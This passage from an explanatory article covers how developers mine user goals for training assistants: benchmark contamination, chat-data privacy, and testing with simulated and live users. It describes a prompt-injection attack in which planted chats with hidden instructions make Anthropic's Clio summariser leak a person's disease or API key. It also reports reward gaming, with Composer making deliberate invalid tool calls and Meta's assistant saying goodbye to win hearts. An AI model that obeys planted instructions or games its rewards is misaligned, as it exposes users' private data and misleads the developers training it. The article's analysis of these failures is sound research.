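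Naous and colleagues split the data for UserLM by user, so nobody's conversations appeared in both the training and test sets. They also removed recurring templates, one of which had appeared in 81,196 conversations. After these steps, the opening messages in the two sets had a 4.19% overlap in runs of seven words. This is a good way to prevent memorisation, but the users in both sets had still all chosen to use the same free service.

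*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) shows how much it can help to train on data from the same source as the test. The source was Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The researchers fine-tuned a small model three times, varying only the share of the training data that came from the Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o judging its replies against those of Llama 3.1 8B, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

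| Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Repeated questions probably explain only a small part of the gain. In a sample of Arena traffic, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-duplicates. If 9% of ArenaHard's prompts had close matches in the training data, winning all of them would add at most 9 points, but the model gained 26. Most of the improvement presumably came from practising on similar questions and learning the kind of answer that does well in the Arena.

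Because the model's MMLU score didn't rise, Singh and colleagues conclude that it was overfitting to the Arena. That is plausible, but MMLU is a multiple-choice test and wouldn't show whether the model had become better at helping people in conversation. Some of the gain might have carried over to users outside the Arena, and ArenaHard can't measure how much.

### What the remedies miss

Date cut-offs help because a model can't have trained on a task newer than itself. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) continually collects new tasks from GitHub and flags any score that includes issues older than the model's release. One version of DeepSeek V3 solved 39.7% of SWE-bench Verified but 21.3% of the SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025. Llama 3.3 70B solved 18.1% and 11.2%, respectively.

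These drops can't all be attributed to contamination. People had screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, whereas SWE-rebench relied on automated checks, and Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some of its tasks may be badly described or unsolvable. A new issue can also concern old code, so a date cut-off doesn't remove a model's familiarity with the project. The benchmark also needs a constant supply of new tasks, because this month's may be in the next model's training data.

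In *Learning to Commit*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) apply a cut-off within a single repository. Their agent takes notes on 24 past changes and then attempts seven later ones, which keeps the later changes out of the notes. They say this design guarantees zero leakage, but if the repository were public, the underlying language model could have seen those changes in its own training. Their repository was internal, so this probably wasn't a problem, but it could become one if they extend the method to public projects, as they hope to.

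A developer can split the data by repository, keeping whole test projects out of the training set, as Jimenez and colleagues did when they took their training data from 37 projects outside SWE-bench. This prevents RL from teaching the assistant the conventions of the test projects, but the model has probably already read some of them, such as Django, during pretraining.

**Searching for near-duplicates.** *Tmax* (2026), which describes a way to train agents that work at a terminal, counts a training task as overlapping if its description shares any run of 13 tokens with a benchmark task. It found no overlap with either of its benchmarks. This check rules out copied descriptions but can miss two different descriptions of the same task. For example, one pipeline might use the text of issue 412, about bracketed amounts crashing the bank-statement library, while another has a model write a new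 request from the pull request. The two descriptions might not share 13 tokens in a row, even though the fix and the hidden tests are identical. For code, a developer can catch this by comparing repositories and pull request numbers, but chats have no such identifiers.

Developers can also use embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers, to search for similar meanings. *Tulu 3* (2024) tried this and found it hard to tell a reworded test question from a different question on a similar subject. It went back to matching runs of eight tokens, and removed 5.4% of the GPT-4 conversations in WildChat for overlapping with its safety tests. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) combined the two methods. For each benchmark question, software collects the most similar training examples by wording and by meaning, and Claude Opus 4.6 judges whether the closest ones are contaminated.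 This should catch more paraphrases, but it covers only the data for fine-tuning and RL.

Another option is to look for signs of memorisation in the assistant's answers. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that agents' patches had little in common with the gold patches, but acknowledges that this doesn't rule out contamination. It also reports that Anthropic excludes tasks with signs of memorisation from its headline SWE-bench scores.

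**Private or newly written tasks** are probably the best protection against memorised answers, but they are slow and expensive to produce. OpenAI points to GDPval, a benchmark for which experts wrote the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. In July, OpenAI also called for coding benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically to test models. However, Balloccu and colleagues point out that even a new or restricted dataset can reach a model's developer if someone pastes it into a chat service that trains on its users' messages.

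### The same gaps in the test

Even if these remedies worked perfectly and no test task resembled anything in the training data, a high score on a test mined in the same way as the goal set couldn't show that the goal set matches what real users want. Both sets leave out code changes that came without tests, the question about storing amounts as decimals or whole pence, and the request that a scientist never made because they expected a poor answer. A high score shows only that the assistant can handle new goals of the kind that survive mining.

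Training goals and test tasks can share filters as well as sources. Badertdinov and colleagues drew their benchmark of 294 tasks from the same pipeline as their 21,336 training tasks. To rate task quality, they trained a model on labels that people had assigned while creating SWE-bench Verified. A successor, *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026), has 32,079 training tasks in 20 programming languages. It keeps a task only if three language models all rate the request as clear enough, using a rubric adapted from SWE-bench Verified. This is a sensible way to remove unfair tasks, but it means the training set leaves out similar kinds of tasks to the benchmark.

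Cleaning up a benchmark can even widen the gap between its tasks and real requests. In revising SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues repaired 119 tasks whose tests had checked for something the request didn't mention, mostly by adding the missing detail to the request. This made the tasks fairer but even less like the short messages programmers send. The best agent solves 99.4% of the revised set. But new features and bug fixes, which made up nearly all of the original benchmark, were only 45% of what JetBrains users asked for, so we can infer very little from that score about how well the agent would handle their other requests.

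A shared gap also distorts decisions about what to train on. Suppose a developer is choosing between two goal sets. Set A contains only features and fixes, while set B replaces some of these with explanations, plans and reviews. The table shows how well an assistant trained on each set might do if 45% of real users' requests are for features and fixes.

| Trained on | Features and fixes | Everything else | Score on a mined test | Score with real users |
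|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 80% | 40% | 80% | 58% |
| Set B | 76% | 60% | 76% | 67% |

The mined test contains only features and fixes, so it favours set A by 4 points, although set B would serve real users better by 9. A developer who uses this test to choose every source and filter will keep moving the goal set towards the test and may move it further from what users need. In the Chatbot Arena experiment, a developer who looked only at ArenaHard would have added as much Arena data as possible. But Singh and colleagues note that the Arena's visitors lean towards software developers. In a released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The Arena also limits prompts to 12,000 characters, so ArenaHard would never penalise a model for handling long documents badly.

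A test from the same source as the training goals is still useful. A low score indicates a problem regardless of what the test leaves out, and a gain on WildBench probably means the assistant has improved for people like WildChat's users. To learn whether it has improved for other people, the developer needs a test that leaves out different things. For example, the developer could test an assistant trained on merged pull requests with requests sampled from a code editor, including those that only a person can grade. These requests would also leave some uses out, but doing well on them would be better evidence that the goal set matches real use than doing well on another thousand pull requests.

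## Whose data may be mined, and what does privacy protection remove?

Some goals are missing from a goal set because of rules about whose records a developer may use, or because of the steps the developer takes to hide people's identities. WildChat's users agreed to share their chats in return for free access, and anyone can read a public repository. The companies that run the big assistants hold far more conversations, and their own terms determine which ones they may train on.

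### The companies' rules

Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained models on people's interactions with its coding assistant, Copilot, if they have an individual plan (Free, Pro or Pro+) and have not opted out. The data include what they type, the code around their cursor, file names, and the suggestions they accept or modify. Modified suggestions should be especially useful for goal mining, because the edit shows what the user wanted instead. GitHub had already trained on interactions from Microsoft's employees, and reports that users then accepted more suggestions in several programming languages.

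The policy excludes business and enterprise plans, repositories that enterprises own, and private repositories "at rest", meaning the files as GitHub stores them. But when someone uses Copilot in a private repository, GitHub may train on the code that Copilot processes. If the bank-statement library were private and its maintainer asked Copilot to fix the import, GitHub could train on the code around the fix, but not on the rest of the repository. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, opting out stops only future collection.

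Anthropic and OpenAI have similar rules:

| | Individual plans | Exceptions after opting out | Business plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | On unless the user opts out | – | Excluded |
| Claude | The user chooses in the settings | Chats the user rates; chats that Anthropic flags for safety review | Off by default |
| ChatGPT | On unless the user opts out | Chats the user rates | Off by default |

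The consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* also covers Claude Code used with an individual plan. The business version covers Claude for Work and the API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* makes the same distinction between individuals and businesses, and OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* confirms that sharing is on by default for its Free, Plus and Pro plans. Users can also withhold a single conversation by using an incognito chat in Claude or a temporary chat in ChatGPT.

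Claude's setting for allowing training on users' chats can be described as either opt-in or opt-out. Anthropic introduced it in 2025, and existing users had to make a choice by 8 October to keep using Claude. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes this as giving users a choice. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) interprets the revised policy as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because it permits training unless the user turns the setting off. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise.

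These policies give general permission to improve models. That could cover extracting goals from chats or training a user simulator on them, but the companies don't say whether they do either.

### Messages from companies that closed

Business conversations are mostly off limits, but a company can sell its own records, and some do so when they shut down. Forbes reported on this trade in April 2026, and beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data* (2026) reproduces much of the report. When the transcription company cielo24 closed, it sold 13 years of emails, work tickets and messages from the workplace chat service Slack for "hundreds of thousands of dollars". SimpleClosure, a start-up that helps other companies shut down, has handled nearly 100 such deals in a year, according to Landymore's *Your Former Employer Is Selling Your Slacks and Emails to Train AI*. TechSpot gives the usual price as $10,000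 to $100,000, less than cielo24 received.

The buyers use these records to build simulated workplaces in which AI agents practise office tasks. One supplier, micro1, sells access to a mock holding company where agents can manage calendars and do financial work. Landymore reports that Anthropic has considered spending $1 billion in a year on training environments of this general kind.

Such records could be useful for goal mining because a Slack archive may contain discussions that neither a chat log nor a repository keeps, such as a manager's vague request, the questions that followed, and the file that resolved it. It may also contain management problems that people rarely bring to a chatbot. However, the archives come from companies that failed, and they probably over-represent small start-ups.

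The employees wrote most of these messages, but the company sells them. "It's identifiable people," Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Forbes. His organisation has written to a US Senate committee to urge closer federal oversight of how AI businesses obtain training data. SimpleClosure says it removes all identifying information before a sale. Because this is hard to do, it was still testing parts of its sales platform in April. Bobby Samuels, whose company also sells data to AI developers, warned that if sellers anonymise records badly, buyers could see what particular people did, and a model could later reveal it.

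### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, which is information about an identified or identifiable person. One basis is consent, and another is legitimate interest, which lets a company use data without consent as long as people's rights don't outweigh its reasons for doing so. GitHub relies on legitimate interest for users in the UK and the European Economic Area, who have a right to object.

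AI developers often rely on legitimate interest as their legal basis for training on personal data, but lawyers have disputed whether it is valid. EU governments want to settle the question and agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that a new GDPR article would expressly let companies use personal data to develop and run AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. The governments would keep the existing definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

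None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to adopt its own position in February 2027, and then Parliament and the governments have to negotiate with the European Commission. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the governments' position to be contentious. The privacy campaign group noyb (2026) calls it the "digital expropriation" of Europeans.

A developer can avoid these requirements if its data is anonymous, because the GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data. The EU's data protection regulators published draft guidance on this in July 2026, EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), and Inside Privacy (2026) notes that they took comments until 30 October. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) summarises the draft as three tests:

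- Isolation: no unique combination of details belongs to a single person.
- Linkage: nobody can connect the record to other data about the same person.
- Inference: nobody can deduce anything specific and meaningful about an individual.

Data that passes all three is anonymous. Data that fails one may still be anonymous, but the holder has to look more closely.

Suppose a mined goal is to tell parents that the village school's only physics teacher is leaving because of illness. It contains no names, but anyone from the village could work out who the teacher is. The user's consent doesn't cover the teacher, who didn't write the chat. Whether the goal is personal data can also depend on who holds it. It could be personal data for the developer, who may still have the original chat with the school's name in it, but anonymous for a company that buys only the goal set and has much less information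 to identify the teacher.

### When a short description identifies someone

Public chat logs contain a lot of personal detail. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) prints medical questions from the WildChat log that give people's ages, sexes, symptoms and test results. Software had already searched the log for names and other identifiers, but such software misses some, and the remaining details can be enough to recognise a person.

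Writing a short goal statement removes much of this, but far from all. Annamalai and colleagues used a language model to write 100 realistic medical chats about invented patients. They asked small models to describe each user's request without personally identifiable information, which is almost the same step as writing an intent statement for training. The table shows how often each kind of detail remained in the descriptions.

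| Model writing the description | Age | Sex | Symptoms | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 44% | 63% | 92% | 73% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 2% | 53% | 42% | 39% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 35% | 57% | 51% | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 22% | 53% | 27% | 49% |

The instruction gave names, locations and phone numbers as examples but did not mention illnesses, so the models may not have treated a disease as identifying. They are also small, and one is quite old. A current model with a more precise instruction would probably remove more.

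But some of these details are part of the goal. An assistant needs to know a patient's age to give good advice about a fever, and a judge needs to know it to score that advice. A vague intent statement, like the tenant's, protects privacy but loses such details. A developer could instead replace details with similar ones, such as changing a five-year-old girl to a six-year-old boy. This would keep the goal specific, but someone would have to check that the new details made medical sense.

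A model may also repeat its training data. Annamalai and colleagues cite earlier attacks that extracted training text word for word from language models. The risk is probably greatest for user simulators, which learn to imitate what users typed. An assistant trained against a simulator should be less likely to memorise a user's exact words, but the simulator may still repeat them to it during training.

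### Hiding people in groups

A stronger protection is to publish descriptions of groups of conversations and never of a single one. Anthropic built a tool called Clio for this, now renamed Anthropic Insights, to study how people use Claude. It works in five steps:

1. Describe. A small model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out identifying details.
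2. Group. Software turns each answer into an embedding and groups similar ones.
3. Drop. It discards groups with too few conversations or users. Annamalai and colleagues use a minimum of 50 conversations.
4. Summarise. A larger model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and two sentences.
5. Audit. Another model rates the privacy of each summary from 1 to 5, and the software removes those rated 1 or 2.

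Clio is a research tool, but according to *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, Anthropic also uses tools derived from this kind of research to filter or obscure sensitive data in its training chats. A developer could also base training goals on Clio's summaries, so that no goal described any one person's conversation.

Annamalai and colleagues found a way to make a local copy of Clio reveal a single person's secret. An attacker who knows someone's age, sex and one symptom can try to learn their disease by sending Claude 49 chats that mention those facts, so that Clio will probably group them with the target's chat. Each chat also contains hidden instructions for the summarising model to state the disease. If the target's chat joins the other 49, the group reaches Clio's minimum size of 50 and Clio publishes a summary that names the disease. Otherwise Clio drops the group, so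 the minimum size, which was meant to protect the target, lets the attacker confirm that the attack worked.

The researchers tried this on their 100 medical chats, mixing each one separately with 1,000 chats from WildChat. When Clio ran on Qwen models, the attack named a disease for 65 of the 100 targets and was nearly always right. With Claude models, for which Anthropic had written Clio's instructions, it named a disease for 17 and was right every time. Guessing a disease for every target from the known facts alone was right 22% of the time, but the attacker can't tell which guesses to trust.

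The attack became much harder with more data. The figures below are for Claude models and an attacker who knows five symptoms.

| Conversations analysed | Targets whose disease the attack named |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 2% |

The last row represents two people, and both answers were correct. Exposing two medical records is still a failure for a system meant to expose none, but the exposure is far below 65%.

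Across the four model families, the attack extracted the disease from 163 summaries, and the auditing model flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top rating, on the grounds that age and sex are common facts and the summaries contained no names.

The weakness extends beyond medicine. In 100 further chats, an invented user asked for an app and supplied an API key, a kind of password for software. The attack recovered 56 of the keys. In the other 44 chats, the first model had already left the key out of its description. The user's insistence that the key appear exactly as written made leaks more likely, but a goal statement containing a working key would still be a serious problem in a training set.

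Anthropic considers planted chats impractical in the real system. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) points out that the company publishes the dates of a study only afterwards, and that each study uses a random sample from a very large number of conversations. If a study sampled one conversation in a thousand, the attacker would need to plant about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the sample, and the target's own chat would be included only one time in a thousand, whereas in the experiments it was always included.

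Anthropic also gave specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the summaries of the spring 2026 studies, and they couldn't identify anyone. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit didn't cover planted chats, and that outside researchers who know a study's design, or people they know, could time an attack to coincide with it. They add that malicious users reportedly already send Claude millions of conversations. On current evidence, Clio seems safe for most people, but it doesn't guarantee any particular person's privacy.

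### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does offer a guarantee. The developer adds random noise, so that the published result would be almost as likely if any one conversation were missing. Let M be the procedure that produces the result, and let D and D′ be two sets of conversations that differ in only one. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results S,

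P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

The smaller ε is, the less the result can depend on one conversation. δ is a small allowance for cases where this limit fails, and it can be zero.

Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that your conversation is in the data. With δ = 0, seeing the result can change the odds by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 0.04, this factor is 1.04, and their estimate can rise to at most 51%. If ε is 1, it can rise to 73%. If ε is 25, the factor is about 72 billion, and their estimate can rise to almost 100%.

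The simplest way to achieve this for a count is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical with a sharp peak at zero. The typical size of the noise is 1/ε. The table shows where 95% of published counts would fall.

| True number of conversations | ε = 1 | ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 57 to 63 | −15 to 135 |
| 10,000 | 9,997 to 10,003 | 9,925 to 10,075 |

The strict setting hardly affects the common goal, but it effectively hides the rare one, because a count of 60 is hard to tell from a count of zero.

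*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents a differentially private counterpart to Clio. The system groups conversations with a private algorithm, privately selects keywords from each group, and summarises the keywords. Annamalai and colleagues tried their attack on a version of this system that they had made as vulnerable as possible. At ε = 25 with Claude models, the attacker identified the correct disease 48% of the time, compared with 100% for Clio. Noise had made the system insert diseases that nobody in the group had, so the attacker could no longer trust the answer. At ε = 50, the attacker was correct 65% of the time. Both settings give almost no formal protection, and a real system would use much smaller values of ε.

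Google has used Urania on 2.1 million conversations in which people asked Gemini to make or edit images. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, report a total ε of at most 0.04, with δ = 0. Random sampling helped achieve this, because an outsider can't know whether a given conversation was sampled. The guarantee covers a single conversation, but many people have more than one. Someone with 100 conversations in the data has an effective ε of up to 4, which could raise an outsider's belief from 50% to 98%.

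Researchers disagree about how much the noise reduces usefulness. Tucker-Ray and colleagues note that in Urania's original tests, evaluators preferred some of its summaries to those from a system without the privacy guarantee. Annamalai and colleagues, citing the same work, say that Urania does much worse on measures such as how many topics it covers. Both can be true if Urania describes common topics well and misses others. In Google's own study, the noise prevented precise comparisons of how people word different kinds of request.

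The results are about 800 groups with titles such as "Restaurant Menu Design with Food Images and Pricing". These groups would help a developer decide how many menu tasks to include. But they leave out which restaurant it was and what the owner disliked about the first draft, so someone would have to invent the goals.

Another approach is to train a language model on real requests with differential privacy and then have it write new ones. During training, the developer limits how much any one request can change the model, and adds noise. The new requests could contain realistic details without copying anyone's. But a request that only a few people made would have little effect on the model. Annamalai and colleagues cite evidence that the losses from differential privacy are often largest for unusual cases and under-represented groups, which a goal set mined from chats already covers poorly.

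### The cost to coverage

Minimum group sizes remove rare goals by design. The studies that Anthropic ran for outside researchers each used about 250,000 conversations. With a minimum of 50, a goal would have to occur in at least one conversation in 5,000 to form its own group. A goal that came up once in 10,000 would have about 25 conversations, so the software would either drop it or merge it into a broader group whose summary might not mention it. Yet if people had a billion conversations with the assistant, 100,000 would be about that goal. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially because the Imperial College team connected one group with a particular open-source project. A larger sample would offset the higher minimums, since they are numbers of users or conversations, not percentages.

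A developer that trains directly on chats, with permission, doesn't need a minimum size, but it gets only the chats that people allow. This affects the data much like people's reluctance to ask. Suppose 5% of requests are about health, and people withhold half of those and a fifth of all others, by opting out or using a temporary chat. Health would then make up 3.2% of what the developer can use. The developer could give the remaining health requests more weight, but the missing ones may well be different, since somebody might share a question about a cold and hide one about an HIV test.

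These percentages are invented, because the companies' policies don't include figures on who opts out. People who worry about privacy probably opt out more often, including lawyers, doctors and others with duties of confidentiality. When ChatGPT users who have opted out rate a reply, OpenAI can still train on that conversation. It can therefore train only on rated conversations from these users, which are presumably the unusually good and bad ones.

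Excluding data from business plans probably removes the most. WSU's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* (2026) requires university staff to use Copilot on the university's code only through business or enterprise licences, unless they turn training off on a personal plan and get written approval first. Where employers have rules like this, the remaining professional conversations come mainly from freelancers, very small firms and people who ignore the rules. Their work may differ from that of a large organisation, where a request often depends on old internal software and on what another department will accept. Public repositories and the archives of failed start-ups don't make up for this loss.

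Privacy measures can also make it harder to infer the goals that remain. Anthropic separates chats from the user's ID before using them for training. Unless the company replaces the ID with a random label, a developer can't use a person's other requests to help infer their goals, limit the influence of a prolific user, or split the training and test data by user.

Mistakes are also harder to spot if nobody may read the original conversations. Anthropic warns that Claude will answer a question about every conversation, even when it has nothing to base the answer on. For example, if asked about users' attitudes to running, it might conclude that someone who wants book recommendations prefers sitting down. Anthropic removed one set of answers from the University of Oxford's study because it suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading groups. A goal extractor that had to name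 a goal for every chat could make the same kind of mistake, and a developer who saw only the summaries might not notice.

Still, a developer can use protected summaries to find what its training data lacks. Anthropic's studies of its chat product seem to have included users whether or not they allowed training, while its Claude Code sample came only from people who did. A company could compare the mix of requests from all its users with that from users who allow training. If legal questions were twice as common in the first group, it could pay lawyers to write some, without anyone reading private chats.

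## Do assistants trained on mined goals serve real users better?

A developer who pays lawyers to fill a gap in the goal set still has to find out whether the assistant gets better for anyone who uses it. Simulated users give the weakest evidence, because an assistant can do well with them by adapting to habits that only language models have. People recruited for a study are better judges, but they usually work on tasks the researchers chose and have little at stake. Live users could provide the best evidence because they bring their own problems, but the developer mostly sees what they do next, such as keeping some code or tapping a heart, and has to guess whether they got what they wanted.

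### MIMESIS: a simulated user as a training partner

In *MIMESIS*, a Meta project from October 2026, Phan, Huynh and colleagues first measured how much a simulated user can distort a test. They gave one GPT-5.5 agent tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent uses software tools to help a user. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people. It succeeded 82% to 84% of the time when any of three leading models played the user, and less than 49% of the time when either of two small pretrained models did.

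They then built a more realistic user, MIMESIS, in three steps:

1. It learned to predict users' messages in real conversations, as UserLM does.
2. It learned to write a private thought before each message, using the notes that ThoughtTrace participants had written about their own conversations. The simulator that Naous and colleagues built had only Gemini's guesses to learn from.
3. It practised many simulation tasks with RL, including a new one based on 13 awkward habits found in ThoughtTrace. These include hiding some of one's criteria, gradually moving the goalposts and not cooperating with clarifying questions. The reward was higher if the simulator showed the habit naturally, at a sensible moment and without contradicting the facts of the scenario. It lost reward for describing the habit instead of acting it out.

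The larger version, with nine billion parameters, scored 94.0 on a test of how closely whole conversations match those of real users, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5. Its lead on a broader index of simulation skills was much smaller, at 65.7 to 64.9.

Finally, the researchers froze the simulator and trained agents with it. They used the same RL method and tasks as for an agent trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. They tested each agent in eight environments with nine simulated users that it had not trained with.

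| Trained with | Average score | Range across the nine users |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 26.10 | 24.51–27.59 |
| MIMESIS | 29.54 | 27.21–31.10 |
| MIMESIS and coaching | 31.09 | 29.72–32.53 |

MIMESIS gave better results than GPT-5.5 with every one of the nine users, and coaching improved the results with all nine again. In coaching, another model reads the agent's reply, the simulated user's private thought and the user's next message. It then writes a short note on how the reply could have been better. A copy of the agent that can see this note works out how likely it would now be to write each token of the original reply. Training reinforces each token with weight

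g = σ(β(log p′ − log p)),

where p is the token's probability without the note, p′ is its probability with the note, β sets the sensitivity, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. With β = 1, a token that the note makes twice as likely gets a weight of 2/3, and one that it makes half as likely gets 1/3. The agent receives no notes once it is in use.

Nobody has tested whether these gains hold with real people. All nine test users were language models, and the six that also appear in the comparison of simulators scored below MIMESIS on the broader index. The tasks were the same for every agent, so the experiment did not test whether mined goals are better than other goals.

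### What recruited people preferred

Suh and colleagues tested their assistants on 283 recruited participants, who were asked to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement on a subject from a list, such as learning a new language as an adult. Each participant exchanged at least five messages with two anonymous assistants. The two replies appeared side by side each time, and the participant chose the better one before the conversation continued from there.

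| Comparison | Share of choices won by the first | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with SFTUser vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with SFTUser vs trained with a prompted simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |
| Trained with a prompted simulator vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |

Both trained assistants had practised on goals extracted from WildChat. Training on mined goals can therefore produce an assistant that people prefer, but it made no detectable difference when the simulator was poor. The study had no assistant trained on invented goals, so it doesn't show that mining the goals helped.

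Tests with simulated users gave more favorable results than tests with real people. The researchers also paired the assistants with a second simulator, fitted to real chats, that none of them had trained with. In conversations with this second simulator, the assistant trained with the prompted simulator scored 73.0 out of 100, compared with 61.1 for the untrained assistant. Yet people showed no preference between the two assistants. The judging models that gave those scores had also supplied the training reward, so the assistant may have learned to produce responses that these models score highly. The agents trained with MIMESIS had different tasks and a different scoring system, but their gain of 3.4 points could also fail to carry over to real users.

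Participants often described the assistant trained with SFTUser as more personal and better at following the conversation, though some found it long-winded. The assistant was a small model, and the study covered only writing. The 16 people who built houses with AssistanceZero and the 75 who wrote with DiscoverLLM's assistants also did tasks that researchers had set.

### Learning from live users at Cursor

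A developer can also release the assistant and reward it according to how current users respond, instead of having a model infer what past users wanted. Goals then appear in training as often as they do in the product, so q matches p for current users and the tasks they already request.

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on the reactions of real users, as Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* in March 2026. Software in the editor records these reactions, and Cursor turns them into rewards, adjusts the model, checks it for regressions and releases it. Each cycle uses billions of tokens from real sessions and takes about five hours, so users are reacting to almost the same model that Cursor is adjusting. Jackson and colleagues say it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer, and that a simulated user always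 introduces some error.

In A/B tests, which compare versions of a product on different groups of users, the new version's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times by 10.3%. These are probably relative changes, so if 20% of replies had drawn a dissatisfied message before, 19.4% would now. Jackson and colleagues don't report the number of users or the margins of error, and users may have complained less partly because the replies came faster.

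Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. One was to make invalid tool calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Composer uses tool calls to do things like read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, even though the user got nothing useful in those cases. Real attempts at the tasks usually earned a penalty, which made them rarer, while nothing discouraged invalid calls. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

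The other problem is more relevant to whether user behaviour is a good measure of goals. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and a clarifying question contains no code for a user to reject. Composer therefore learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, and it edited less and less until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. In the earlier example of the failing test, the penalty for asking gave the assistant a reason to guess when it was sure enough. Without that penalty, asking always scores 1, and guessing can never score higher, however obvious the answer.

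Users' actions after a reply are also ambiguous evidence of what they wanted. They may keep code because it is good or because nobody has looked at it closely. The shop owner who asked for payment retries would probably keep code that charges customers twice, at least until a customer complained, whereas Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, so each trick the model finds works like a bug report. That is a fair point about failures users notice, but the shop owner wouldn't report the double charge at first.

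### Meta's experiments with user feedback

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant using what WildChat users typed after an unsatisfactory reply. They classified 26.5% of all user messages as repeat attempts at a request that included some feedback. For example, if a user asked for more statistics, a model rewrote the earlier reply to include them, and the researchers trained the assistant to prefer the rewrite. They didn't need the user's overall goal to be stated, although a model did summarise each user's tastes from past conversations.

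Ten people each compared replies at 50 points in sampled conversations and chose the trained assistant over the original 72.6% of the time. A second method, in which a reward model ranked possible replies using the summary of the user's tastes, was chosen 74.0% of the time. They were judging replies to other people's requests, so they were closer to raters than to users.

The users' feedback did help. A judging model preferred the assistant's replies to ChatGPT's originals 52.0% of the time when the rewrites had used the feedback, and 46.3% when they hadn't. But the method also depended on another model to filter out bad rewrites. In the tests based on real users' requests, the gain was 23.4 points with the filter and 2.5 without it. Some feedback should be ignored. *WildReward* (2026), which also mines WildChat's follow-up messages, found users complaining after a model had correctly refused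 a sensitive request. Skipping the inferred goal therefore doesn't remove selection bias, because a model still decides which users' reactions count.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses no reward model. A model can often improve its answer after reading the user's next message, so the paper trains the model to give the improved answer from the start.

Meta has also tried using feedback from live users. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained the company's assistant to write replies that were likely to receive a heart, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to keep using the assistant. The other rewards were for helpfulness and safety, and the researchers varied the weight on hearts:

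| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Each version answered at least a million live prompts. The 28% increase in hearts amounts to about 28 more per 100,000 messages. The helpfulness score comes from a model trained on annotators' preferences, so users may not have noticed a drop of that size.

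When Meta's assistant was trained on hearts, it learned to say goodbye, because people often give a heart as they leave a conversation. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in every message. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Composer learned to ask too many questions, and Meta's assistant probably learned to ask too few, because each was trained on a reward that didn't measure whether the user needed to be asked.

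*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a later Meta project improved the chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In week-long tests with live users, seven of eight new versions increased engagement, measured by how regularly people used the chatbots and how much those people used them. The exception was version 12. A reward model trained on user traffic rated its replies better 70.7% of the time, an unusually high win rate, but use per active user fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that it had optimized too hard for an imperfect reward, and now treats win rates above 65% as a warning.

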